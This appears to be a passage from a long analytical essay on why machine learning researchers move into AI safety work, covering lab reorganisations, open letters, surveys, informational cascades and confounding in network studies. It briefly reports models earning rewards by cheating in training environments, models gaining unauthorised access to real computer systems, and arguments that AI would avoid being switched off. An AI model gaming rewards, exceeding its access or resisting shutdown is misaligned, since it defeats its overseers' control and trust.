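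| He thought companies were too hungry for the best models to be careful enough | The problem |
| Safety research had become less theoretical and suited his skills better | The problem and personal |

Irpan mentions other people but doesn't count any of them among these reasons. The one who discussed careers with him gave an argument for staying in robotics: research rewards specialists, and robotics was a speciality. Irpan thought this made sense but left anyway, because he expected other fields to run into the kinds of difficulty roboticists already knew. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is a Berkeley professor known for her research on robots that work with people. Seeing her in that job might encourage a roboticist, but Irpan doesn't mention her.

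His contact with the safety community was slight. He had supported effective altruism from about 2015 to 2018 and made connections that later led him to some Bay Area events. He had no LessWrong account, though people sent him posts from the site. He was careful to explain that he could think safety important without endorsing the community that had written so much about it, and he complained about having to explain this. A visible link between the subject and the community may make researchers like him hesitate. A safety team inside his company let him work on the subject without joining any other group.

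He estimated the risk of catastrophe by breaking it into steps, such as whether advanced AI would develop goals, whether it would then seek power and whether it would succeed. He arrived at about 2%, which he thought was high enough to deserve attention. Many people in the field give far higher figures, so he doesn't seem to have simply adopted his new colleagues' view.

The delay before he moved also had little to do with AI. After he first thought of leaving robotics, his team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle contest whose winners must write the next one. Writing it took up his 2022, and he spent much of 2023 recovering. By then, ChatGPT was in wide use and safety researchers had plenty of experiments to offer him. If he had moved in 2021, he might have given different reasons.

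Researchers explaining a career change to readers naturally focus on ideas, as Grosse did, and may not notice what their workplace contributed. Irpan needed a safety team that would take a roboticist and a company that would let him wind down his projects and transfer, but he treats both as background. Without them, he would have had to resign to act on the same reasons, and he wrote that the move might not be permanent.

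### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic describes much of its safety work as a job for the whole company, and many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* require people in different departments to coordinate. A recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for a strong machine learning background but did not require specific safety experience. This is encouraging for researchers who want to move into safety but have not worked in it before.

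A company's willingness to let safety concerns delay other work is better evidence of the standing of safety work than its roadmaps or job advertisements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April the company froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for roughly a month. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use, some because a model could earn rewards by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The people who had built the environments had to test and fix them, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company published this account after its models had gained unauthorised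 access to real computer systems, so it had a strong reason to show that it took safety seriously. Still, a month's freeze is a substantial delay, and the researchers whose work stopped will have noticed who had the authority to stop it.

Safety researchers at OpenAI have been through repeated reorganisations. In July 2023 the company set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling systems more capable than people, and it dissolved the team in May 2024. In July 2026 it merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). On 28 July one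 OpenAI employee signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the job title "Misalignment Preparedness", and another signed as head of safety, though employees may keep their job titles after a team is disbanded.

Merging a safety team into the department that builds the models could raise or lower the standing of safety work. Safety researchers may see new systems earlier and find it easier to get changes made, but they may also report to someone whose main task is to release a better model. A capabilities researcher in the same department might find it easier to transfer to the safety team, though she would have reason to wonder whether it would still exist in a year.

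At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They worked on safety and alignment, and two had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in, and that talking to METR was part of his work, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied firing them for raising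 safety concerns and said that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. But a researcher considering joining a safety team will act on what she believes happened, and the three warned that news of their dismissal had already made former colleagues more cautious. If so, the firings could discourage transfers even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

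There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who leads its work on AGI safety and alignment, told Wiblin that no argument convinces him that AI will turn against people by default, but that several make it plausible enough to justify considerable effort, which is why he works in the area. Someone with moderate views might find it easier to work for him than for a leader who expects disaster. Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because of friction over publishing his research, according to Willison, in *Career Update*. Carlini already specialised in adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on AI systems, so the move was more a change of employer than of subject. His case suggests that publication rules can lead a researcher to leave a laboratory even if he has no objection to the subject.

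These accounts are too uneven to support a ranking of the three companies. Most public information about Anthropic's practices comes from Anthropic, while much of the public information about OpenAI's comes from reporters and people who have left the company.

### Leaving together

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left around the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to take some people you trust and pursue your own. In his account, disagreement gave the group a reason to leave, and its members were presumably people who trusted one another. Nobody founds a frontier AI company alone, so each person's decision must also have depended on the others leaving.

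Anthropic's founders are harder to describe as researchers who switched to safety work. Chris Olah was already studying the inner workings of neural networks. Others had helped to build large language models and continued to do so at Anthropic, a company whose stated purpose was safety. Irpan notes that people motivated by safety produced the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data, and that these laws became central to capabilities research.

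The Superalignment team is a clearer case in one respect, because one of its two leaders had changed subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, was known for making neural networks more capable, and in 2023 he made alignment his main work. When someone so admired does this, junior colleagues can follow without embarrassment. OpenAI also promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's other leader, Jan Leike, had recruited Aaronson.

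Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI within a day of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, though he may have been polite or bound by an agreement. The timing alone would suggest a shared grievance, but only Leike expressed one. OpenAI then dissolved their team, and its remaining members had to find other posts, so some later departures can be explained without a grievance or the influence of earlier resignations.

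Leike went to Anthropic, and three months later so did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who said he wanted to concentrate on alignment alongside people deeply engaged with it. He said explicitly that OpenAI had not failed to support alignment research. His move looks more like one researcher following others than like a shared complaint, although he may have been drawn by the whole group at Anthropic rather than by Leike in particular. He left Anthropic after about six months.

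If people leave because of a grievance, departures should be common on the teams it affects, even among people who hardly know one another. If they leave because friends did, some departures should come from teams with nothing to complain about. Checking this would require exit dates, team lists and a record of who was close to whom, and only the companies have most of that.

The September 2026 resignations look more like the result of a shared grievance. Benton, who had left Anthropic before Coxon resigned, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little effort on safety and that no single company was the problem. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, attributed his concern in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) to seeing firsthand how fast the systems were improving. Both men could have reached these views on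 their own.

Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but did not follow him in leaving Anthropic, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). Some may have thought they could do more good inside the company. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, had apparently seen the same reason to stay. He wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Like Coxon, he left safety work at a laboratory rather than switching into it.

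### A signature and a reassignment

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures by the evening of 28 July 2026, the day it appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that the number soon passed 1,200. According to a third-party copy of the launch-day list, 533 of the signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

Signing the letter does not show that someone switched to safety work. Many signatories already worked on safety, including Leike, Shah and Ethan Perez, the alignment team lead at Anthropic. Irpan had switched two years before he signed. Others had jobs that have little to do with research, such as recruiting and selling to public bodies. Several OpenAI employees listed their job as pretraining, which is capabilities work. One of them, David Clyde, commented that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. A researcher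 can evidently be that worried and still do capabilities research. He may think one person's resignation would slow nothing down, which is the letter's argument applied to an individual.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, as thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so signing it was not an act of defiance. Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement was also easy to agree with because it asks for the ability to slow down and not for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because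 he wanted any attempt to follow a plan. The statement therefore shows that concern had become respectable at these companies, but not that anyone's research had changed.

A few signatories did go on to leave their jobs. Coxon resigned six weeks after signing, and Engels and O'Callahan later left Google. Three names picked from more than a thousand are weak evidence about the rest, and none of the three moved from capabilities research to a safety team by resigning.

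Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. The effort began in early April, when the company judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so it was not a reaction to the summer's incidents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer, before the incidents became public.

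Anthropic decided on these moves and intended them to be temporary, so they were not career switches into safety work. Most of the people reassigned were product engineers, and much of the work was ordinary computer security, such as cutting the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and blocking outgoing network traffic. The researchers who worked on safeguards came closest to switching, but a few months on a task set by an employer is closer to a temporary duty than to a change of career.

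The episode could still lead people to switch to safety work. People who would never have asked for a transfer got to know safety staff and found out whether they liked the work, without risking their old jobs. Anthropic could compare them a year later with similar colleagues who had not been moved, to see whether more of them had switched to safety permanently. This comparison could be biased, since managers may have sent the people who already cared most about security.

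In early October 2026, the press reported many resignations, dismissals and reorganisations at AI companies. It is hard to find a named researcher in this coverage who moved from capabilities work to a safety team because of the year's incidents. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the press covers resignations that come with a warning but seldom covers internal transfers. Irpan's transfer became widely known because he keeps a blog.

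### Does standing change people or attract them?

Nearly half of the launch-day signatories worked at Anthropic, although Google has many times more employees. Working among people who take the danger seriously may make researchers take it seriously too, or worried people may apply to Anthropic. The second explanation could produce a large difference on its own. In a hypothetical example, two companies each have 100 researchers, of whom 40 at the first and 10 at the second arrive already inclined towards safety. If half of the inclined researchers and 5% of the rest eventually join the safety team at each company, the first ends up with 23 people in safety and the second with 9 or 10, even though neither company's culture made anyone more likely to join.

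A respected safety team can still enlarge the field by attracting researchers who are already worried about AI risk, if they would otherwise have spent their careers improving chatbots. Hiring someone who would have done the same safety research at a university doesn't enlarge the field, though it may give her better models to study.

A company's culture may also make its staff less critical. Someone who works near an admired safety team can easily assume that the team is handling the problem and doesn't need her help. Her friends, salary and shares all give her reasons to think well of her employer. If she does object, she may not be free to say so. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Six of them withheld their names.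 Engadget reported that they also asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who spoke up. Two years later, 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* did so anonymously, though Anthropic's chief executive had signed it by name. Some may have feared their employers, while others may simply have wanted privacy.

The most sought-after researchers seem to be bolder. Curi reports that competition for talent has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given top scientists much leverage. Researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped shift the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. They may be claiming too much credit, because executives had other reasons to adapt, including a public backlash against AI.

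Researchers may also influence the standing of safety work. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must give priority to safety if they want to keep their best researchers. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, similarly argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep people. He was urging more pressure on the companies, so he had a motive to believe that pressure works. But a company with that fear might give its safety team more chips and prominence mainly to reassure everyone else. Some worried capabilities researchers would then want to join the team, while others would feel better about staying where they were.

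## Arguments and events that change minds without personal contact

A researcher can decide to work on AI safety without anyone persuading her in person. She might read an argument and find no flaw in it, see a new model do something she thought was decades away, or watch a system she built cheat at its task. Many researchers who moved into safety give reasons like these, as Irpan mostly did. If they are right about why they moved, their friends in the field may have made little difference.

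The timing of some of these changes is the best evidence for independent reasoning. Bengio had long understood the argument that AI could escape human control, but he acted on it only after he concluded from ChatGPT that human-level AI might be close. Anyone can try a new model and draw the same conclusion alone, so people who have never met may change their minds in the same month.

### Hinton's reasons

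Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton explained his change of mind to MIT Technology Review. For decades he had assumed that neural networks would improve as researchers made them more like brains, but language models made him doubt this. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest models of the time had perhaps a trillion, yet GPT-4 stored far more facts than any one person knows. Hinton inferred that the models' way of learning might be better than the brain's. Thousands of identical copies of a model can also train on different data and pool the results, while people have to explain things to each other in words.

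Hinton drew this argument from his own expertise, and he mentioned no friend or colleague in it. Colleagues may still have influenced him. Duvenaud and Grosse, at the University of Toronto, where Hinton had taught for decades, had decided to work on safety six years earlier. Bengio, a longtime collaborator, reached a similar conclusion the same spring. But Hinton and Bengio had both just seen GPT-4, which explains the timing at least as well as influence between them does.

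Hinton changed his mind about the risks of AI but did not take up technical safety research. He said he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering many details, and he has mostly given public warnings since. A 35-year-old researcher convinced by his argument would still have to decide whether to give up her current research topic.

### What 97 researchers made of the arguments

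In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford put the main arguments to 97 AI researchers in 40- to 60-minute conversations. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. They are therefore more representative of the field than respondents to a LessWrong survey, although those who agreed to talk may have been unusually curious about the future of AI.

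Gates asked about two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. For each argument, 55 of the 97 said at some point that it was valid, a generous count because it includes people who also raised objections. Sceptics often said that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or that testing and human oversight would catch it.

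Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. The following numbers for the first argument come from the published percentages and exclude two people who gave no clear opinion of it.

| Opinion of the first argument | Researchers | Answered the question about alignment work | Interested, or already doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 55 | 37 | 12 |
| Not valid | 40 | 13 | 4 |

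Among researchers who said whether they wanted to work on the problem, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. But Gates tended not to ask researchers who had dismissed the arguments, so the 13 sceptics who answered were probably the most receptive of the 40. If everyone who wasn't asked was uninterested, the rates would be 22% and 10%. Either way, 25 of the 37 who accepted the argument and answered did not want to work on the problem.

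The researchers interviewed in 2022 gave reasons for not working on AI safety that had little to do with whether the argument for it was sound. They had other priorities and skills, or thought that people closer to the frontier should do the work. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, but there were few striking ones then. Almost all of those who were interested said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The same interviews might go differently now, because researchers can find examples in newspaper reports of the 2026 incidents.

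Expectations about whether and when AGI would arrive also mattered. None of the 21 researchers who thought it would never arrive expressed interest in alignment work, compared with 22% of those who thought it would. Only about five of the 21 answered the question, so this is weak evidence, but interest was also lower among those who expected AGI later. Hinton and Bengio became concerned when they came to expect AGI sooner.

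The researchers' specialities may also have affected their opinions. About 70% of those in reinforcement learning accepted the first argument, compared with 43% of those in computer vision. Someone who trains agents with rewards has probably seen one collect the reward without doing the task, and may need less persuading that a more capable system could do the same. But each group had only about 20 members, and the differences between specialities were inconsistent across questions.

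Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new in their work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Gates didn't ask what the new actions were or in which direction the beliefs had changed. A lasting effect was less common among researchers who had accepted the first argument (45%) than among the rest (60%), and some of the sceptics may just have worked out their objections more fully.

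These effects can't be credited entirely to the arguments, because a person delivered them. Gates listened for most of an hour and could answer each objection as it came up. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) invited someone else to take over the project and listed friendliness and familiarity with the arguments among the qualities that would help. Some of the researchers may also have given a kind answer to a friendly email. To measure the effect of the arguments alone, Gates would have had to send them in writing to a random half of the researchers and talk to the other half. The interviews do suggest that a well-informed stranger can influence researchers.

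### Does learning raise concern?

Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to worry more. Field (2025) surveyed researchers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, where P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Of the 1,090 people invited, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

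Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Gates's second argument rests on this idea, which 63% of respondents had never heard of or knew only by name. Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

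These differences are easy to overstate. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people exaggerate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even that may come largely from the ten or so safety researchers, if they know the term well and reject that belief about as firmly as Field's safety researchers did. With plausible figures for the spread of answers, combining about ten such people with 90 others among whom knowledge and concern are unrelated would produce a correlation of about −0.2.

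Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching people about safety should make them more concerned. But the concern may come first, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about safety and learn its terms. Friends could also be responsible for both the concern and the familiarity. For example, coherent extrapolated volition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Few researchers outside the rationalist and related communities use the term, so a person who knows it has probably spent time among people who are worried about AI.

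A randomised experiment within the survey tested whether reading raises concern. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a Wired article about preventing misuse of AI, didn't mention AGI and served as a comparison. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects.

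This is evidence against the idea that a good argument changes researchers' minds immediately, but it is weaker evidence about slower change. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text. Bengio read a whole book by Russell in 2019 and didn't act on it for more than three years. A better test would give researchers a month of reading and ask about their work two years later.

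### How eleven people in the field say they began

Around 2022, an interviewer asked eleven people in AI safety about their careers and heard much more about texts than about people. The interviewer's short biographies allow a rough count of what first interested each person in AI safety.

| Starting point | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| A text | 8 | Bajgar, Casper, Emmons, Kumar, Perez, Saunders, Shovelain, Turner |
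| A person | 1 | Hendrycks |
| A group | 1 | Gates |
| An event | 0 | |
| Unclear | 1 | Wentworth |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was important to three of them. Alex Turner read it in 2017 during a doctorate in AI, decided that safety was a serious problem, and changed his research topic and supervisor. Of the eleven cases, his comes closest to a switch caused by a book. He then set out to get to know safety researchers before he won an internship, so he may have needed other people to get into the field, though not to convince him.

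Several others are harder to classify. Stephen Casper also changed direction after reading Bostrom, but he already belonged to an effective altruism club. Justin Shovelain did some of his early reading on a mailing list, which is a group as well as a source of texts. Dan Hendrycks went into AI because an acquaintance suggested it, although a book on ethics had already motivated him to do good. Ondrej Bajgar read an online article that convinced him AI would be enormously important, and took a job in machine learning at IBM. He became worried later, when he went to big conferences and saw the field moving fast with little attention to long-term effects. His biography doesn't mention anyone persuading him of this, so he may be the best example in the set of someone who changed course because of what he saw at work.

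The interviewer warned that the eleven were not a random sample and that survivorship bias was likely. The group could not include anyone who had read *Superintelligence* and found it unconvincing. All eleven were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one of them, so they were likely to meet people who recommended these particular books. Most had also turned to safety as students. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of a larger group, respondents gave books and other writings only about half as much credit as specific people.

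### A reader who could not make up her mind

One such reader was a data scientist in Finland, who wrote in 2022 about her attempts to form an opinion on AI risk. She had a master's degree in machine learning and about five years' experience, and she helped run the national effective altruism group.

In 2019 an acquaintance recommended Paul Christiano's papers to her. She looked him up, found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and took it for a list of ordinary good practices that industry would adopt anyway. When she finished *Superintelligence* in 2021, she took the danger less seriously, partly because Bostrom had suggested borrowing values from AIs built by aliens in other universes. Russell's *Human Compatible* seemed much more sensible to her. She now thought researchers could approach the problem in meaningful ways, but it still seemed remote from anything she could build. She also took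 an introductory course, and by the end she could explain why several easy solutions would fail but still had no settled view.

She then asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced. Their most common answer was that they had started reading because they had always thought the subject important. She asked only a handful of friends, but their answers are consistent with concern usually leading to learning. Three people on her course had worked in machine learning before they turned to safety, and all three told her that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. The book had the opposite effect on her, so its influence must depend a good deal on the reader.

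Even her private reading had a social side. She noticed that in discussions she put on a persona that used the right slang and talked about safety as something "we" should work on, which made it harder to tell what she really thought. She feared that she might have to leave a movement she loved if she decided the risk was unimportant, and she expected that most of her friends outside the movement would not take her seriously if she decided it was important. Meanwhile, other members of her group had deferred to her as the expert and become less worried about AI because she seemed unconvinced, although she had not made up her mind.

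### When ten converts are not ten judgements

Her friends' mistake has a well-known counterpart in economics, the informational cascade, in which a person does best to follow those before her whatever her own evidence indicates. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that people can sensibly copy one another until their choices carry no new information.

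Suppose ten researchers decide, one after another, whether to move to AI safety. Moving is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, and at the start the two are equally likely. Each studies the question alone and has a 70% chance of reaching the correct answer. Each can see what the earlier researchers chose but not what they found.

Chen goes first. Her study favours moving, so she moves. Okafor's study also favours moving, and he follows. Silva's study comes out against. She can work out that the other two must have found reasons to move, because each would have stayed otherwise. The odds that moving is right are therefore

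(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3,

or 70%. Silva moves, against her own evidence, and she is right to. She would also have moved if her study had favoured it, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision as she did. All ten end up in AI safety.

If their ten choices were independent judgements, the odds that they are right would be (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. But the choices reveal the results of only two studies, and the other eight might all have found reasons to stay. The odds are therefore (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%.

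If Chen and Okafor had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out and Silva would have started afresh. A cascade begins as soon as such a pair agrees, and the chance that it leads everyone to the wrong choice is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 16%,

however many people join it. If eleven researchers pooled their findings and followed the majority, they would be wrong only 8% of the time, and a larger group would do better still. These figures assume that a person whose evidence is evenly balanced trusts her own study, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, do in their review of later work. In the 1992 version she tosses a coin, and the risk of a wrong cascade rises to 25%.

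A famous researcher who moves first can start a cascade alone. If Chen's judgement is right 80% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Okafor should follow her even when his own study comes out against moving, because the odds are still 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, in favour. Everyone after him should do the same. Ten researchers who turned to safety because Hinton was worried might then reflect only Hinton's judgement, even if each had studied the question carefully.

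The same reasoning applies to researchers who ignored AI risk. When Krueger arrived in Montreal, he found that most of his colleagues hadn't really thought about it. Each of them could see that distinguished people ignored it, and could reasonably have concluded there was nothing to look into. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that cascades rest on so little information that even modest public news can overturn them. ChatGPT's release was much bigger news than that. If machine learning had been in a cascade of indifference, the release could have led many researchers to act on doubts they already had, which would look from outside like a wave of sudden conversions.

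Unlike the researchers in the model, real researchers talk to each other, and many publish their reasons at length. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if everyone could see the evidence behind earlier choices, information would keep accumulating and people would eventually choose correctly. Someone who reads Irpan's explanation of his move is close to that situation, while someone who only counts the famous names under an open letter is close to Silva's. A career change is also hard to reverse, so safety researchers might stay in the field after the evidence that brought them there has weakened.

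### In defence of deferring

Silva did well to defer, because following the others gave her a 70% chance of being right, compared with 30% if she had trusted her own study. Most researchers are in her position on most questions outside their speciality. A roboticist who wants to judge the risk from AI on her own would need to assess forecasts of progress, theories of how models acquire goals and the likely behaviour of governments, and she would probably do some of this badly. She already defers to experts when she accepts her doctor's advice without repeating the clinical trials.

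Insisting on independent judgement can also keep good people out. When Neel Nanda entered the field, others told him to form his own view of the problem instead of working on it because cleverer people cared about it. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he calls this "incredibly stressful" and writes that it almost made him give up. He later concluded that people can do good safety research without first settling the big questions for themselves. For example, a newcomer who works out how a network stores facts may produce useful results even if her estimate of the risk of catastrophe is poor.

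Deferring to experts is harder when they disagree. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts it close to zero. A researcher has to decide which of them to trust, and if she picks the one her friends admire, she is deferring to her friends. She will also have to choose projects once she works on safety, and if she never understood why people expect AI systems to go wrong, she may spend years on a problem that has little to do with the danger that brought her into the field.

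Silva's choice mainly harms the people who come after her, because they can't tell that her own study pointed the other way. She could prevent much of that harm by telling them. She would still move to AI safety, but the fourth researcher would have three findings to consider instead of two.

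## Estimating how much is social influence

Researchers who have switched to AI safety almost certainly form clusters of people who know one another. Persuasion might explain these clusters, but the same clusters could appear if nobody had persuaded anybody, because researchers who are disposed to care about safety tend to meet one another and react to the same news.

### An example with 1,000 researchers

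Suppose that half of 1,000 machine learning researchers are disposed towards safety work, perhaps because they have always worried about what their inventions might do. Over the next few years, 8% of the disposed researchers and 1% of the others will switch to safety work. Among the disposed researchers, 60% have a contact who works on safety, compared with 20% of the others. Assume for now that these contacts have no influence on who switches.

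Of the 400 researchers who know a safety researcher, 300 are disposed to work on safety. Of those 300, 24 switch, as does one of the other 100, so 25 of the 400 switch (6.25%). Of the 600 who don't know a safety researcher, 20 switch (3.33%). Knowing a safety researcher seems to almost double a person's chance of switching, even though it has no effect in this example.

Now suppose that contact really does double each person's chance.

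| Group | Researchers | Switches if contact does nothing | Switches if contact doubles the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposed, with a contact | 300 | 24 | 48 |
| Disposed, without a contact | 200 | 16 | 16 |
| Not disposed, with a contact | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Not disposed, without a contact | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 45 | 70 |

Contact raises the number of switches from 45 to 70, so it causes 25 of the 70, or 36%. An analyst who can't see which researchers were disposed to switch would find that 12.5% of those with a contact switched, compared with 3.33% of the rest. At the lower rate, about 13 of the 400 researchers with a contact would have switched, but 50 did. She would attribute the other 37 switches, or 52% of the total, to contact.

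She could improve her estimate by measuring disposition. Suppose a questionnaire sorts 80% of each group correctly, and she compares only people with the same result. Her estimate falls from 52% to 47%, which is still far too high, because each category still includes both disposed and undisposed people, and the disposed people are more likely to have a contact.

Her original figures are also consistent with contact having no effect. For example, 280 of the researchers might each have a 25% chance of switching, and the other 720 no chance. If 200 of the 280 have a contact, and so do 200 of the 720, then 50 of the 400 people with a contact will switch and 20 of the 600 without one, as before. The same counts are therefore compatible with contact causing none of the switches, 36% of them or 52%. Surveying a million researchers instead of a thousand wouldn't help, because the proportions would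 be the same.

### Why more records may not settle it

The economist Charles Manski studied a similar difficulty and named it the reflection problem. His *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics or people could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image caused the person's movements, the person caused the image's, or both responded to something else.

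Groups pose this problem because each member belongs to the average that may be influencing the others. The mathematics is easiest to see in a simplified version of the model that Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analysed. Let a be the share of a laboratory's researchers who would switch for their own reasons, and let β measure how strongly each person's chance of switching rises with the share of colleagues who switch. If the share who switch is m, then

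m = a + βm, so m = a / (1 − β).

A laboratory where 10% of researchers switched could have β = 0, meaning no social influence, and a = 10%. It could also have β = 0.5 and a = 5%, or β = 0.8 and a = 2%. Suppose a good lecture gives another 1% of researchers reasons of their own to switch. The share who switch rises by one percentage point if β is 0, by two if it is 0.5 and by five if it is 0.8, because researchers who switch influence others more when β is higher.

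Manski also showed that an analyst who doesn't already know whose behaviour people respond to can't find out from data on behaviour alone. A roboticist might respond to her laboratory, her old classmates, or a few famous people she has never met. If the analyst defines her group narrowly enough, say as Bay Area roboticists who use reinforcement learning and read about AI risk, the group's average choice will predict hers well even without influence, because the traits that define the group include her own reasons for switching to AI safety. Manski observed that many economists dismissed social effects as illusions while sociologists treated them as fundamental, and he thought they could go on disagreeing because they could not readily settle the question with the available data. The dispute over insularity in AI safety may last for the same reason.

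Records of who knows whom are dated and more detailed than group averages, but Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that such records generally can't separate influence from selection on unmeasured traits. Their example is two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian might have jumped because Joey inspired him. They might instead have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which came from the same taste for thrills that made both of them jump. Or both might have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, as it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying.

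To see how the proof works, suppose Chen switches to safety in 2023 and her friend Okafor switches in 2024. Chen's switch is evidence about her disposition, which the analyst can't observe directly. Because friends tend to be alike, it is also evidence about Okafor's disposition, which affects whether he switches. Her switch therefore predicts his even if the two have never discussed AI. Accounting for the order of the switches, Okafor's earlier choices or a third friend's choices doesn't remove this link. To remove it, the analyst has to measure everything about disposition that affects switching, or everything about it that affects who becomes friends. Otherwise the analyst has to make strong assumptions about how people behave, and these may be wrong.

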